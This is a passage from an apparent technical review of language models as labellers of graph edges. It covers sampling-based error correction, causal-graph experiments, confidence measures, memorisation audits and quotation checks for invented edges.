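The correction also assumes that the model's error rates are the same in the sample as in the full graph. The share of linked pairs can differ, so half the sample can be edges, but the unlinked pairs must be typical of those in the full graph. Most unlinked pairs in a large graph are obviously unrelated, so checkers who look only at near misses will probably overestimate the false-positive rate.

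*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used a model to decide which pairs of items from different reviews of a scientific paper were similar, a task close to edge labelling. The researchers corrected the results for 65,704 pairs using 164 that people had checked. The model found 61 of the 70 similar pairs in this sample and wrongly matched 3 of the 94 others. Three errors are compatible with a false-positive rate anywhere from about 1% to 9%, and the researchers included this uncertainty in their intervals. However, the sample contained no pairs in which humans had written both reviews, so they had to assume that the error rates were the same for those pairs.

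A model's error rates as an annotator, measured on one set of items, can be badly wrong for another. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, compared how accurately two models answered exam questions, using a third model as the judge. On biology questions, the judge's recall minus its false-positive rate was 0.38 for one model's answers and only 0.09 for the other's. In one of the comparisons, applying the same error rates to both models led to a confident but wrong conclusion about which was better. Comparing two graphs using error rates from only one of them carries the same risk.

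Even a perfect correction fixes only the edge count. The owner of the 200-node graph would learn that it has about 400 true edges, but the graph would still contain 2,330 edges, and the owner wouldn't know which 1,970 to delete.

### Choosing which pairs to check

The most direct way to remove false edges is to check every edge the model labels as present. In the 200-node graph, this means 2,330 checks instead of 39,800. If the checkers make no mistakes, they will delete all 1,970 false edges and keep the 360 true ones. The graph will still lack the 40 edges the model missed. Finding these takes many checks because only about one in 940 of the model's "no" labels is wrong.

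In record matching, it makes sense to start by checking the links that join two large groups. The ten false links between the two phones would take only minutes to check, and removing them would prevent 10,000 false edges.

When there are too many asserted edges to check, researchers often ask people to check the pairs on which models disagree. Aguda, Siddagangappa and colleagues (2024) tried this in *Large Language Models as Financial Data Annotators*, using typed edges between entities in company reports, such as "subsidiary of". GPT-4 matched the experts' labels on at most 65% of the 3,598 pairs, compared with 41% for crowd workers. They scored each pair by how much the annotators agreed, with partial credit for similar labels. They concluded that models could label about 65% of the pairs and that experts should label the rest.

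But accuracy also dropped among the 20% of pairs with the highest agreement. Most of the models made the same mistakes there, for instance choosing "agreement with" when the correct label was "shares of". Checking only the pairs where models disagreed would have missed these errors, which is a reason to also check some pairs chosen at random.

Expert labels can also improve the labelling rules, as well as correct individual pairs. In *Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree*, He, Zhou and colleagues (2026) had six models label 6,595 statements from tutoring sessions and picked out cases where the models strongly disagreed. Experts labelled some of these cases and explained their reasons, and a model used their answers to rewrite the rules. Models matched expert labels 64.9% of the time with the new rules, compared with 57.8% with rules that experts had refined over six months. The experts needed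 only a few additional hours. The study labelled text rather than graph edges, but the same method could improve an unclear definition of an edge type such as "attacks" or "causes".

A sample of difficult pairs alone overstates the model's error rate. Researchers can correct for this by recording each pair's chance of selection and giving more weight to pairs that were less likely to be chosen. The correction works only if every pair has some chance of selection. One method that Baumann and colleagues tested meets this condition by mixing 10% uniform sampling into a selection made up mostly of pairs with a high predicted chance of error. In their experiments, though, the choice of sampling method mattered much less than how researchers used the human labels afterwards.

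### Mistakes in the checked sample

Human checkers make mistakes too, and false links have a larger effect when edges are rare. If checkers wrongly linked 1% of the unlinked pairs in the 200-node graph, they would add 394 false edges and roughly double the apparent number of edges. Unclear labelling rules cause some of these mistakes. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* recommends using disagreement between models to find such rules, and reporting a range of results if ambiguity remains.

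Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing LLM-Based Data Annotation with Error Decomposition*, propose a small test to separate ambiguity from model error. Two people who did not help create the reference labels receive the same instructions as the model. If they make the same kinds of mistakes, the researchers attribute part of the model's error to the task. Their formula is only a rough guide. When people and the model err equally often, it attributes just half of the model's errors to the task, even if ambiguity caused all of them.

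Checkers can also apply the wrong standard. *When the Text Is Silent* (2026) examines the labels models gave when a text didn't contain the answer, such as a person's occupation, and the correct label was "cannot determine". Of the unsupported labels, 98.6% matched verified facts about the person's namesake, so a checker using those facts would have accepted almost all of them. When the task is to decide whether a passage supports an edge, checkers have to compare the label with the passage.

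### How much of the saving remains

One objection is that the checking removes much of the reason for using a model. Aguda and colleagues estimated that GPT-4 would label their 3,598 pairs for $24 to $51, compared with $389 for a single crowd worker. But if experts have to label 35% of the pairs, the model can save at most 65% of their time, and checking the model's labels would reduce that saving further.

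When the goal is to estimate a number, human labels alone may work better than human labels combined with a model's. Lee and colleagues compared using human labels to correct a model's results with using the same labels to estimate the answer directly. On Chatbot Arena, where people vote on which of two chatbot answers is better, the direct estimates were more precise than the corrected results from any of the seven model judges tested, though stronger judges such as Claude Opus 4.6 came closer. On AlpacaEval, an easier benchmark, GPT-4.1-mini was already good enough to improve on the human labels alone.

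The correction works particularly poorly on sparse graphs. By the same formula, the corrected estimate for the 200-node graph has nearly seven times the variance of one based on human labels alone. The model's false-positive rate would have to fall from 5% to about 0.7% before the correction was worth using.

A method called PPI++, which Fiedler found more stable, starts from the human estimate and uses the model's labels only to refine it. With the error rates in this example, it would make 300 human checks about as informative as 345, so for counting edges, the model's 39,800 labels would add about as much information as 45 more human checks.

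The case for using the model is stronger when the goal is to build the graph, because a human sample can estimate the number of edges but can't locate the ones outside the sample. Checking all 2,330 pairs the model labels as edges takes about 6% of the work of labelling every pair by hand and recovers 90% of the true edges. The saving depends mainly on the false-positive rate. At a rate of 20%, people would have to check more than 8,000 pairs, compared with about 400 at 0.1%.

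## The case that models report association, not the relation asked about

Checking a sample by hand can reveal how often a model is wrong, but not why. Sceptics who study causal graphs suggest that a model asked whether one thing directly causes another instead answers the easier question of whether the two are related. Asked whether viral exposure directly causes a positive test, it would say yes because they are related, and it might say yes to the reverse question for the same reason. If the sceptics are right, false edges should be most common between nodes that are connected in some other way.

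Two variables can also be related without either causing the other, if a hidden third variable affects both. In an example from *Causal Parrots* (Zečević, Willig and colleagues, 2023), countries that eat more chocolate have more Nobel laureates per head (a correlation of 0.791), probably because wealth raises both.

### Early optimism and the "parrot" objection

The first tests of models on causal graphs were encouraging. Long, Schuster and Piché (2023), in *Can Large Language Models Build Causal Graphs?*, tested GPT-3 on four small medical graphs. For each possible edge, the model scored one statement implying that the edge exists and another implying that it doesn't, and the higher-scoring statement counted as its answer. On every graph, at least one wording gave accuracy well above 50%. But opening the statement with "According to medical doctors" raised accuracy from 75% to 100% on a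 cancer graph and lowered it from 67% to 33% on a diabetes graph. The graphs had at most 12 possible edges, so a few changed answers could change accuracy a lot. Long and colleagues concluded that experts should verify any graph built this way. They also warned that people online probably use "cause" more loosely than medical journals do.

Kıcıman, Ness and colleagues (2023) were more optimistic in *Causal Reasoning and Large Language Models*, because models did well on questions about pairs of variables when given only the variables' names and descriptions. A common test of this kind presents two variables, one known to cause the other, and asks which is the cause. Like Gorur and colleagues' choice between support and attack, this test includes no unlinked pairs.

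Zečević and colleagues offered a less flattering explanation of these successes. A scientist can learn that altitude affects temperature by analysing measurements from many places, while a language model can learn it from a Wikipedia article. Measurements can't establish what causes what without further assumptions, but text often contains explicit causal statements. On their account, a model that answers correctly is repeating such statements from its training text, so they call these models "causal parrots".

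This objection matters less for labelling edges than for deciding whether models understand causation. A label that a model repeats from its training text is still correct if the text is right. Problems arise when the text is wrong or doesn't cover the pair. The text may also describe smoking as a cause of cancer without specifying whether the effect is direct, because that depends on which other nodes are in the graph.

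The 2025 position paper *LLM Cannot Discover Causality, and Should Be Restricted to Non-Decisional Support* makes a broader argument from the fact that language models predict each word from all the words before it. Suppose X affects Y only through Z. Once Z is known, knowing X doesn't help predict Y, but the paper argues that a model with both X and Z in its context will use both. It concludes that word order, irrelevant details and the distance between two terms in a text all affect a model's causal answers. These are plausible sources of error, but the argument doesn't show that errors are unavoidable, because a model can learn to give X no weight when Z is present. Experiments are needed to find out how often models make this mistake.

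### Twelve models on six causal graphs

Kumar and colleagues provide the most detailed evidence. They tested 12 open-weight models with 4 to 72 billion parameters against six reference graphs, which have 7 to 186 nodes and cover subjects such as river ecology, vaccination and liver disease. The five prompts supplied the variable names alone, names with definitions, definitions with a request for reasoning, definitions with five examples, or all of these together.

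Averaged across prompts, recall was higher than precision in 68 of the 72 combinations of model and graph. Kumar and colleagues take this as a sign that models assert too many edges. It is weaker evidence than it seems, because a program that answered yes to half of all pairs at random would also have much higher recall than precision on a sparse graph. The number of edits needed to correct the graph is more informative. On Munin1, an average model's graph would need roughly 9,000 to 11,000 edits, while an empty graph would need 273, one for each true edge.

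Larger models scored higher on some graphs. On the vaccination graph, the average F1 was 0.280 for the small models and 0.403 for the large ones, but on Munin1 it was 0.031 for both groups.

To test the sceptics' explanation, the researchers sorted the unlinked pairs by how the two variables were related in the reference graph. The table gives the share of pairs for which the models answered that A causes B. The figure for true edges is the average of the published recall scores, weighted by the number of edges in each graph.

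| Relation in the reference graph | Labelled "A causes B" | False edges with stated confidence of at least 80% |
|---|---:|---:|
| A directly causes B | about 51% | – |
| A causes B through other nodes | 40.0% | 80.8% |
| B directly causes A | 36.0% | 84.6% |
| Any other unlinked pair | 28.2% | 78.4% |

As the sceptics would predict, models answered yes more often when the variables were related, even if the relation was indirect or ran the other way. They also stated high confidence in most of these mistakes. The pooled figures come mainly from Munin1, which supplied 83% of the pairs, but indirect pairs had a higher false-positive rate than other pairs on all six graphs, and reversed pairs did on five.

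However, this confusion explains only a small part of the problem. About 89% of the false edges were in the "other" category. If the models had added false edges to indirect and reversed pairs only as often as to other pairs, the total would have been 3% lower. These figures understate the role of association, since "other" includes pairs that share a common cause and pairs in which B causes A through other nodes. But these models also seem to answer yes too readily whatever the relation.

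The wording of the prompts makes the figure for indirect pairs hard to interpret. Kumar and colleagues describe all five prompts as being about direct causes, but the question in them is "does A cause B?" In three prompts, directness comes up only in the request for a confidence figure, and in the other two it is absent from the instructions. Viral exposure causes positive tests, so "yes" would be a reasonable answer to "does A cause B?" even though it creates a false edge.

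The worked examples may have encouraged this reading. One labels ultraviolet radiation a cause of skin cancer, and its sample reasoning describes a chain in which radiation damages DNA, the damage triggers mutations, and the mutations lead to a tumour. The prompt with this reasoning produced the most confident errors. Models given that prompt asserted an edge with at least 80% confidence for 55.2% of indirect pairs, compared with 13.6% when they saw only names.

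Reversed pairs, such as a positive test causing an infection, are better evidence for the sceptics because they are wrong under any reading of "cause". The false-positive rate was about eight percentage points higher for these pairs than for the others.

### One question with three answers

The separate yes/no questions might also have caused some of the errors, since a model could answer yes in both directions without comparing them. Kumar and colleagues therefore tested four of the models on four of the graphs with a single question per pair. The prompt asked explicitly about direct causation and allowed only one of three answers: A directly causes B, B directly causes A, or there is no direct edge.

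F1 improved for three of the four models, but only Gemma-4-31B's graphs also needed fewer corrections. Llama-3.3-70B's average recall rose from 0.076 to 0.795, but it added so many false edges that its graphs needed about four times as many corrections as before. On Munin1, the share of unlinked pairs that received an edge ranged from 13.2% for Phi-4 to 91.0% for Llama.

Llama found 99% of the Munin1 edges that ran from the first variable in the prompt to the second and none that ran the other way, apparently because it chose the first answer for nearly every pair. These errors don't look like a confusion between association and causation. Qwen3-4B also found no edges running from the second variable to the first. A preference for one answer can therefore produce many reversed edges, and swapping the order of the variables would reveal it.

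*Large Language Models are Effective Priors for Causal Graph Discovery*, an earlier study by Darvariu, Hailes and Musolesi (2024), found that three-way questions helped in every setting tested, which seems to contradict these mixed results. But the study compared them with questions that offered only two answers, "A causes B" and "B causes A", so the model could not reject an edge. Kumar and colleagues' yes/no questions already let the model reject an edge, so three-way questions had less room to improve the results.

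### Whether confidence can identify the false edges

False edges would be less of a problem if models were less confident in them. Kumar and colleagues compared four measures of confidence. Verbalized confidence is the percentage the model gives in its output. Logit-based confidence comes from the scores the model assigns to "yes" and "no" before it answers. The other two measure agreement, one among a single model's answers to the five prompts and the other among the answers of similarly sized models to one prompt.

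The table shows how well each measure separated correct labels from incorrect ones. It gives the AUROC, which is the chance that a randomly chosen correct label has higher confidence than a randomly chosen incorrect one. A measure no better than chance would score 0.5.

| Measure of confidence | Small models | Large models |
|---|---:|---:|
| Agreement across models | 0.692 | 0.704 |
| Agreement across prompts | 0.661 | 0.772 |
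| Logit-based | 0.611 | 0.582 |
| Verbalized | 0.358 | 0.448 |

Verbalized confidence did worse than chance, probably in part because of the prompts, though the result alone would suggest that models tended to be more confident when they were wrong. Three of the prompts ask for the model's confidence "that A directly causes B". A model that is certain there is no edge could sensibly answer "No, 0%", and the scoring would treat this as zero confidence in a correct label. Llama-3.3-70B seems to have done this on the coal gasifier graph when it saw only names. About 97% of its labels were correct, and its calibration error was so large that its average stated confidence must have been close to zero.

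The prompt that asks for reasoning simply requests a "confidence" figure. With that prompt, Gemma-4-31B's verbalized confidence had an AUROC of 0.83 to 0.90 on the six graphs. Qwen3-32B's ranged from 0.15 to 0.57, so better wording wouldn't fix the problem for every model. The wording doesn't explain the confident false edges either, because a high figure after a "yes" means the same thing on either reading of "confidence".

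Logit-based confidence was often close to 100% whether the label was right or wrong. Rescaling made Gemma-4-31B's confidence scores more realistic but couldn't change any labels.

Agreement worked best. In each size group, the better agreement measure had a higher AUROC than both verbalized and logit-based confidence on all six graphs. This advantage wasn't statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons, but with only six graphs and six comparisons, the lowest possible corrected p-value was 0.1875, so no result could have been significant.

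For the large models, Kumar and colleagues then kept only the edges that at least four of the five prompts supported. This cut graph density by 44.7% and raised precision from 0.250 to 0.331, while F1 barely changed (0.314 to 0.310). For example, a graph with 100 asserted edges, 25 of them true, would shrink to roughly 55 edges, roughly 18 of them true. The threshold removes far more false edges than true ones, but about two-thirds of the remaining edges are still false.

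### Graphs the models may have memorised

The results above could overstate the models' performance, because the reference graphs are public and the models may have been trained on them. Kumar and colleagues checked this by giving each model a graph's source and subject and asking it to list the nodes. They flagged a model if it listed nearly the right number of nodes and recovered more than 85% of them, and then asked it for the edges. Five of the 72 combinations were flagged, all on AsiaM, a seven-node graph about lung disease. Llama-3.3-70B reproduced its edges almost perfectly, with an F1 of 0.941, while Phi-4 scored only 0.500.

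The audit flagged four of the five large models on AsiaM and one of the seven small ones. This may help explain why model size made the biggest difference there, with an average F1 of 0.478 for small models and 0.680 for large ones. The main findings don't depend on AsiaM, which supplied only 42 of the 41,354 pairs. But the audit could easily miss partial memorisation. A model that had memorised half of Munin1's edges would pass unless it could also list about 160 of the graph's 186 nodes.

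Other studies have found that memorisation varies by graph. In *Dynamic Expert-Guided Model Averaging for Causal Discovery* (2026), GPT-5-nano reproduced the original Asia graph almost perfectly from its name, but none of its edges for a property-investment graph were correct. It returned an empty list for Alarm, a graph about patient monitoring. *DMCD* (2026), which combines variable descriptions with statistical tests, found no evidence that its results came from memorised graphs. Its probes included asking the model to complete sentences from the source papers and to name the paper behind each dataset. A model might fail both of these probes and still have memorised some edges.

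A more convincing test uses graphs published after the model's training ended. In *Realizing LLMs' Causal Potential Requires Science-Grounded, Novel Benchmarks*, Srivastava, Nagalapatti and colleagues (2025) collected four such graphs, one on Alzheimer's disease, two on COVID-19 and one on bus delays in Sweden. They had models of GPT-4's generation label each graph in two ways. The pairwise method asks about every pair of nodes, while the breadth-first method works through the graph one node at a time, asking which other nodes each one causes.

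| New graph | Nodes | Edges | Pairwise F1 | Breadth-first F1 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| COVID-19, respiratory | 11 | 20 | 0.30 | 0.60 |
| Alzheimer's disease | 11 | 19 | 0.22 | 0.56 |
| Bus delays | 11 | 10 | 0.29 | 0.31 |
| COVID-19, complications | 63 | 138 | – | 0.05 |

By comparison, the breadth-first method scored 0.93 on the well-known Asia graph, which is about the same size as the three smaller graphs. Memorisation probably explains some of the difference, though Asia's subject may also be easier.

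The pairwise results resemble those of Kumar and colleagues. On the respiratory graph, pairwise questions produced about 27 edges, of which seven were correct. The breadth-first method produced only ten edges on the same graph, and nine were correct. The pairwise answers evidently didn't reflect all the model had learned about the direct causes. This is a problem for the sceptics' view, at least on small graphs, because a model that had learned only which variables were related couldn't have been so precise. The breadth-first method didn't help much with bus delays, and it failed on the large COVID-19 graph.

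These results are for old models, so they don't show how well the strongest current ones would do. New graphs also stop working as tests once they enter the training data. *Leveraging Large Language Models for Causal Discovery* (2026) proposes a test that is easier to renew, which assembles random graphs from concepts in CauseNet, a large graph of causal relations. A model is very unlikely to have seen any of these graphs whole, but it may have seen the individual causal statements. The test can therefore rule out that a model memorised the graph, but not that it is repeating facts, as Zečević and colleagues describe.

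### When a "false" edge depends on the reference graph

Whether an edge is correct also depends on the graph's level of detail. The only node GPT-5-nano left out of the Asia graph records whether a patient has either tuberculosis or lung cancer. In the original graph, both diseases affect the X-ray result through this node, so an edge directly from tuberculosis to the X-ray would be false, but the same edge would be correct in a graph without the node.

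A model therefore needs to know which other nodes are in the graph before it can judge whether a cause is direct. Kumar and colleagues' prompts don't list the other nodes, so even an expert who understood the question would sometimes have to guess. Darvariu and colleagues tested prompts that listed all the variables, and found that these consistently improved the judgements of two Llama models but had no clear effect on Mistral-7B.

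Listing the variables doesn't solve the problem, though. Kitson and Constantinou (2026), in *LLM-Augmented Causal Discovery*, gave three commercial models the complete list of variables for each of 26 graphs and asked for direct causes only. Among the models' false edges, 31% joined variables that were linked indirectly, and another 30% joined variables with a common cause. Only 7% were true edges with the direction reversed. This supports the claim that models confuse related variables with direct causes, but the evidence would be stronger if the paper reported how common such pairs were among all pairs without a true edge.

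The 7% is consistent with the 36.0% that Kumar and colleagues found for reversed pairs. Kumar's figure is the share of reversed pairs that received a false edge, while Kitson and Constantinou's is the share of false edges that were reversed. In Kumar's data, only about 1.5% of false edges were reversed, because reversed pairs are rare.

The five experts who helped build the Alzheimer's graph drew substantially different versions of it. The final version keeps any edge that at least two of them drew, so a model could agree with one of the experts and still be marked wrong. Kumar and colleagues had only one version of each graph, so they couldn't estimate how often this happened. Experts might defend some of the indirect edges, but probably few of the reversed ones, and they are unlikely to defend the thousands of extra edges on Munin1.

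### Using the labels alongside data

Even unreliable labels can be useful when researchers also have measurements of the variables. Measurements can show that two variables are related, and sometimes that the relation disappears once a third variable is held fixed, which suggests that the relation is indirect. But they often can't show which variable is the cause, since with only two correlated variables, "X causes Y" and "Y causes X" can fit the data equally well. A language model's knowledge of the subject may be enough to choose between them.

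Researchers can use the model's labels as a prior, which makes some graphs more likely before the data are considered. Darvariu and colleagues recommend a soft prior that strong evidence can override, so that one wrong label doesn't rule out the correct graph. They tested this with small models from 2023 and 2024 on three well-known graphs, and measured association in the data with mutual information. Mutual information is how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another, and it is the same in both directions.

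They built graphs from the highest-scoring edges and counted the corrections needed. The ranges cover the three models.

| Source of the scores | Asia | Child | Insurance |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Random | 12.6 | 45.3 | 92.1 |
| Model alone | 7.5–9.3 | 43.1–46.9 | 79.6–84.6 |
| Mutual information alone | 7.0 | 25.7 | 68.5 |
| Both combined | 6.2–6.6 | 23.5–31.1 | 56.0–63.4 |

The models did worse than mutual information on all three graphs, and no better than chance on Child, which covers a specialised area of medicine. But combining the models with mutual information gave the best result on every graph. This is evidence against the strongest version of the sceptics' claim, because models that reported only association would have added little to mutual information, which already measures association. Darvariu and colleagues attribute the improvement largely to the models' knowledge of direction.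 They acknowledge that the graphs may have been in the models' training data.

Kitson and Constantinou also found, with newer models (Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4.1 mini), that statistical algorithms were better at finding edges and language models were better at determining their direction. They collected 18 responses for each graph and averaged them into a probability for each edge and direction. They did the same with the results of three statistical algorithms, then gave the two sources equal weight. The algorithms found 80% of the true edges and the language models 60%. Of the true edges that each source found, the language models had the direction right for 96% and the algorithms for 77%.

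The combined graph had a higher F1 than the better of the two sources on 22 of the 26 graphs, with an average gain of 0.056. The algorithms had given the wrong direction or no definite direction for 312 true edges, and adding the models' answers corrected 210 of them.

These gains may be smaller in practice. The algorithms worked from clean, simulated data, and many of the graphs are well known. The researchers tried to prevent recall by renaming the graphs and variables, so that "asia" became "endemic_travel", for example. But Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the new names and descriptions after seeing the reference graph, which could have leaked clues about the edges. A later audit found no link between the estimated leakage and the gains, though another Claude model estimated the leakage.

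On the new graphs, Srivastava and colleagues combined breadth-first labels with the PC algorithm, which removes edges that appear indirect in the data. Their version keeps every edge from the language model, including indirect ones. Even so, the combined method's best F1 scores on the three small graphs ranged from 0.67 to 0.73, compared with 0.31 to 0.60 for the breadth-first labels alone. On the 63-node COVID-19 graph, no method scored above 0.07, with or without a language model.

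## Invented edges when the evidence is in the prompt

The false causal edges in the last section came from models that were given only names or descriptions. Supplying a text or a list of facts usually reduces the number of invented edges but doesn't eliminate them. Some models have asserted extra edges even when the prompt listed every edge in the graph.

Suppose a web page says that Riverside Hospital is considering some scheduling software, and a model has to record which hospitals use which products. The model could assert that Riverside uses the software, which the page doesn't say. It could support the edge with a sentence that isn't on the page. It could also link Riverside to a product that doesn't exist, or label the edge "owns" when the only allowed type is "uses". A program can catch some of these failures, but others need a person or another model to read the text.

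| Failure | What a program can check | What needs a reader |
|---|---|---|
| The text doesn't state the edge | Very little | Whether the passage supports the edge |
| The quotation isn't in the text | Whether the words appear in the source | Whether a near match is a harmless copying error |
| The node doesn't exist | Whether both nodes are on the list | Whether an unlisted name refers to a listed node |
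| The edge type isn't allowed | Whether the type is on the list and can join these kinds of nodes | Whether it is the right type for this pair |

*An LLM + ASP Workflow for Joint Entity-Relation Extraction* (2025) turns the last two checks into logical rules. The rules flag an edge if either node is missing from the node list, or if the edge type is undeclared or doesn't fit the nodes. But an edge can pass such rules and still misuse its type. In an example from *GraphMERT* (2025), a medical graph lists a β-receptor as "part of" a human. This is plausible, but the graph's conventions call for a specific structure, such as the cell membrane.

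Rules can also require information whose accuracy they can't check. In *Automatically Building and Updating a Knowledge Graph of MLIP Models* (2026), a program looks for rule violations, a language model repairs them, and the cycle repeats until none remain. One violation was a missing training dataset for a model called AlchemBERT. The program can confirm that the graph now names a dataset, but not that it is the correct one.

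### Extra edges in a graph-colouring puzzle

In a graph-colouring puzzle, the solver must colour the nodes so that no two linked nodes share a colour. Heyman and Zylberberg (2025), in *Reasoning Large Language Model Errors Arise from Hallucinating Critical Problem Features*, used such puzzles to study models that reason at length before answering. Each prompt listed all the edges. The main test had 500 puzzles with eight nodes and four colours, and 306 of them had a solution. The models were given each puzzle five times as a maths problem and five times as a story about friends who don't want to wear the same colour shirt.

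The models differed widely in accuracy. On the solvable puzzles, Claude 3.7 Sonnet was wrong more than 10% of the time in the maths version and more than 20% in the story version. OpenAI's o3-mini and xAI's Grok 3 Mini, both on their highest reasoning setting, made no mistakes in the maths version. In 2,500 attempts at the story version, o3-mini made two mistakes and Grok 3 Mini made five.

In most mistakes, the model called a solvable puzzle impossible. An invented edge can cause this because it adds a constraint. Heyman and Zylberberg therefore searched the models' reasoning, or their explanations when the reasoning was hidden, for edges that weren't in the prompt. Every model with visible reasoning invented some, and the search probably missed others. The table gives the highest and lowest shares of wrong "impossible" answers that would have been correct if the invented edges had existed.

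| Model and version | Wrong "impossible" answers | Correct if the invented edges existed |
|---|---:|---:|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, story | 16 | 15 (94%) |
| DeepSeek-R1, maths | 39 | 33 (85%) |
| Grok 3 Mini on low, maths | 143 | 17 (12%) |

Written reasoning doesn't always reflect how a model reached its answer, so the researchers also tested whether invented edges cause wrong answers without relying on that reasoning. They had noticed that models tended to invent edges between the last nodes in the list. In the maths version, which numbered the nodes from 0 to 7, the most common invented edge was usually the one between 6 and 7. They then built 400 solvable puzzles that would become impossible if that edge were added. Almost every model made more mistakes on these than on 400 other solvable puzzles with the same numbers of edges. This is strong evidence that invented edges cause wrong answers,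 although the selected puzzles probably also had fewer valid solutions, which could make them harder even when a model invents no edges.

These models are much weaker than today's best, and their task was to use edges in a long argument, not to label them. The results are most relevant when a model has to keep track of many edges in one response. These errors are also unusually easy to catch, because a short program can compare every asserted edge with the list in the prompt, and ordinary prose doesn't come with such a list.

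### A quotation for every edge

Requiring a supporting quotation for each edge can make edges drawn from prose easier to check. *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* does this for graphs of how AI agents reason during scientific tasks. Claude Sonnet 4.5 reads the record of an agent's work in overlapping windows of 20 messages. It labels the nodes, which include hypotheses, tests and pieces of evidence, and adds typed edges in a second pass, such as "contradicts" from a piece of evidence to a hypothesis. The prompt tells it to quote the message that supports each edge and to leave out any edge it is unsure about.

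A program then checks that the quotation appears word for word in the message, that both nodes exist, and that the edge type can join them. An "observes" edge, for example, can only run from a test to a piece of evidence. The checks produced 25,369 warnings:

| Problem | Warnings | Share of warnings |
|---|---:|---:|
| Edge quotation not word for word | 14,200 | 56.0% |
| Node quotation not word for word | 6,549 | 25.8% |
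| Edge type not allowed between these nodes | 2,822 | 11.1% |
| Other corrections | 1,798 | 7.1% |

The required output format prevented the model from giving any edge a type outside the allowed list. The percentages are shares of warnings, so they don't measure how often the model invented an edge. The program deleted the disallowed edges but kept and flagged those with faulty quotations. A flagged edge may still be correct, for instance if the model only changed a word while copying.

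Three experts reviewed graphs from a sample of 25 records. Pairs of experts agreed on 92.1% to 98.8% of the nodes but only 86.8% to 95.6% of the edges, probably because judging an edge means understanding two steps and how they relate. One expert rejected 56 of 433 edges, while another rejected only one, which wasn't among those 56. A human check can therefore give very different error rates depending on who does it.

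The checks also provide little evidence about missing edges. One of the study's main findings, that agents ignored evidence in 68% of the records, is based on evidence nodes with no edge to a later step. If Claude missed such an edge, the agent would appear to have ignored evidence that it used. Reading the records 20 messages at a time may have made links between distant steps especially easy to miss.

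### What a genuine quotation proves

A word-for-word quotation proves that the words are in the source, but not that they support the edge. Duran, Tobler and Vallières (2026), in *Every Edge Needs a Quote*, give an example from a graph of which healthcare organisations use which software. They found the same customer testimonial on several web pages, each time under a different company's name. When they asked a model whether each page showed the named company using the product, it answered yes for three pages and no for a fourth, although the sentence was identical.

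A quotation can also be too short to support a correct edge on its own. One customer in the data wrote that demand among clinicians was greater than "our available licenses". The sentence names neither the hospital nor the product, so a reader needs the rest of the page to see that it supports the edge.

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable by Construction*, measured how often genuine quotations fail to fully support the claims they accompany. They asked 14 models 222 clinical questions and required a quotation from medical guidelines for every claim. A language model then judged whether the quotations fully supported each claim. Claude Opus 5 supplied a word-for-word quotation for 98.0% of its claims, but the quotations fully supported only 37.1%. GPT-5.4 supplied one for 98.3% of its claims, and its quotations fully supported 75.6%.

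Most of the shortfall came from quotations that supported only part of a claim. When the researchers searched the same guideline sections for better quotations, the share of Claude's claims with full support rose to 85.1%. So Claude had mostly quoted too little rather than invented its claims. The shortfall may be smaller for edges, since an edge usually contains less information than a sentence of medical advice.

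Even checking whether a quotation exists can be difficult. In the data that Duran and colleagues collected, about one quotation in eleven joined two genuine pieces of the page and left out the characters between them. An exact match would reject all of these, so their program restores the missing text when at least 75% of the quotation matches the page. Looser matching, however, can accept edges that the text contradicts. In *Clinical Knowledge Graph Construction and Evaluation with Multi-LLMs via Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Das, Atmakuri and colleagues (2026) give "denies smoking" as an example from clinical notes. A program that looked only for "smoking" would find support for an edge recording that the patient smokes. Das, Atmakuri and colleagues add rules for negation, spelling mistakes and synonyms, and count how many apparent inventions turn out to be valid after these corrections.

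A reader has to check more than the wording. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) tells a model judge to check that the passage and the claim are about the same thing, since a planet and a chemical element can share a name. For a claim that somebody said something, the judge must check the speaker, the statement and the time separately.

### Errors passed from nodes to edges

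When a model has to find the nodes as well as link them, mistakes in the nodes also create false edges. *An LLM-Based System for Argument Mining* shows how large this effect can be by comparing a full run, in which the system finds the statements in a text and links them, with a run that starts from the correct statements. The table gives F1 scores out of 100 for both runs and for an older system trained on this kind of data, which also had to find its own nodes.

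| | Medical abstracts | Student essays |
|---|---:|---:|
| Finding nodes | 59.65 | 33.03 |
| Finding links, full run | 20.82 | 0.41 |
| Finding links, correct nodes given | 51.51 | 22.88 |
| Finding links, older trained system | 39.74 | 55.72 |

Node errors lower link scores more than node scores because both ends of a link have to be right. If a system finds 60% of the nodes and its mistakes are independent, it will have both nodes for only 36% of the links. On the medical abstracts, multiplying 36% by the link score with correct nodes predicts a score of about 18 for the full run, close to the actual 21. On the essays, the same calculation predicts about 2.5, well above the actual 0.41, so independent node errors can't explain the whole drop.

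The scoring makes the system look worse than it is, because a node counts as correct only if it matches the reference text exactly. One extra word can make a sensible node count as false, along with every edge attached to it. When the researchers accepted nodes with a similarity of at least 0.6, the node F1 for the essays was about 82 out of 100. People also rated the system's graphs of 42 short textbook arguments, giving them an average of 2.92 out of 3 for faithfulness to the text. They judged meaning rather than exact wording, but these arguments were also much shorter than the essays.

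Even with the correct nodes, the system was worse at finding links in the essays than the older system, which had to find the nodes itself, so better nodes wouldn't fix everything. An edge score from a full run therefore can't show whether the model is bad at linking nodes or just marks their boundaries differently from the reference graph. Rerunning the system with the correct nodes can separate these problems.

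### Whether models reject plausible false edges

Many pipelines try to catch unsupported edges by checking each proposed edge with a second call, either to the same model or to a different one. In *ODKE+* (2025), for example, the second call receives the passage and the proposed edge, and the pipeline keeps the edge only if the model answers that the passage supports it. *PAGR* (2026) explains that an extracted edge shows only that a model judged the passage to state a fact, so the edge should pass a separate check against the text before it enters the graph.

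The check is useful only if the model rejects false triplets, which early models often failed to do. In *KGValidator*, Boylan, Mangla and colleagues (2024) tested models on 150 triplets from each of five datasets. On CoDeX, a set of general facts, GPT-3.5's precision and recall imply that it accepted about 90% of the false triplets when working from memory and about 14% when given information from Wikidata, a public knowledge graph. For GPT-4, the rates were about 12% and 7%. CoDeX comes from Wikidata, so the supplied information often contained the answer. Llama 2 accepted nearly everything with or without evidence.

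Evidence helped less when it was hard to find. On a medical dataset, GPT-4's accuracy was 59% from memory and 57% with information from Wikidata and the web. In one triplet from that set, a research device causes an anatomical abnormality, a claim too vague to look up easily.

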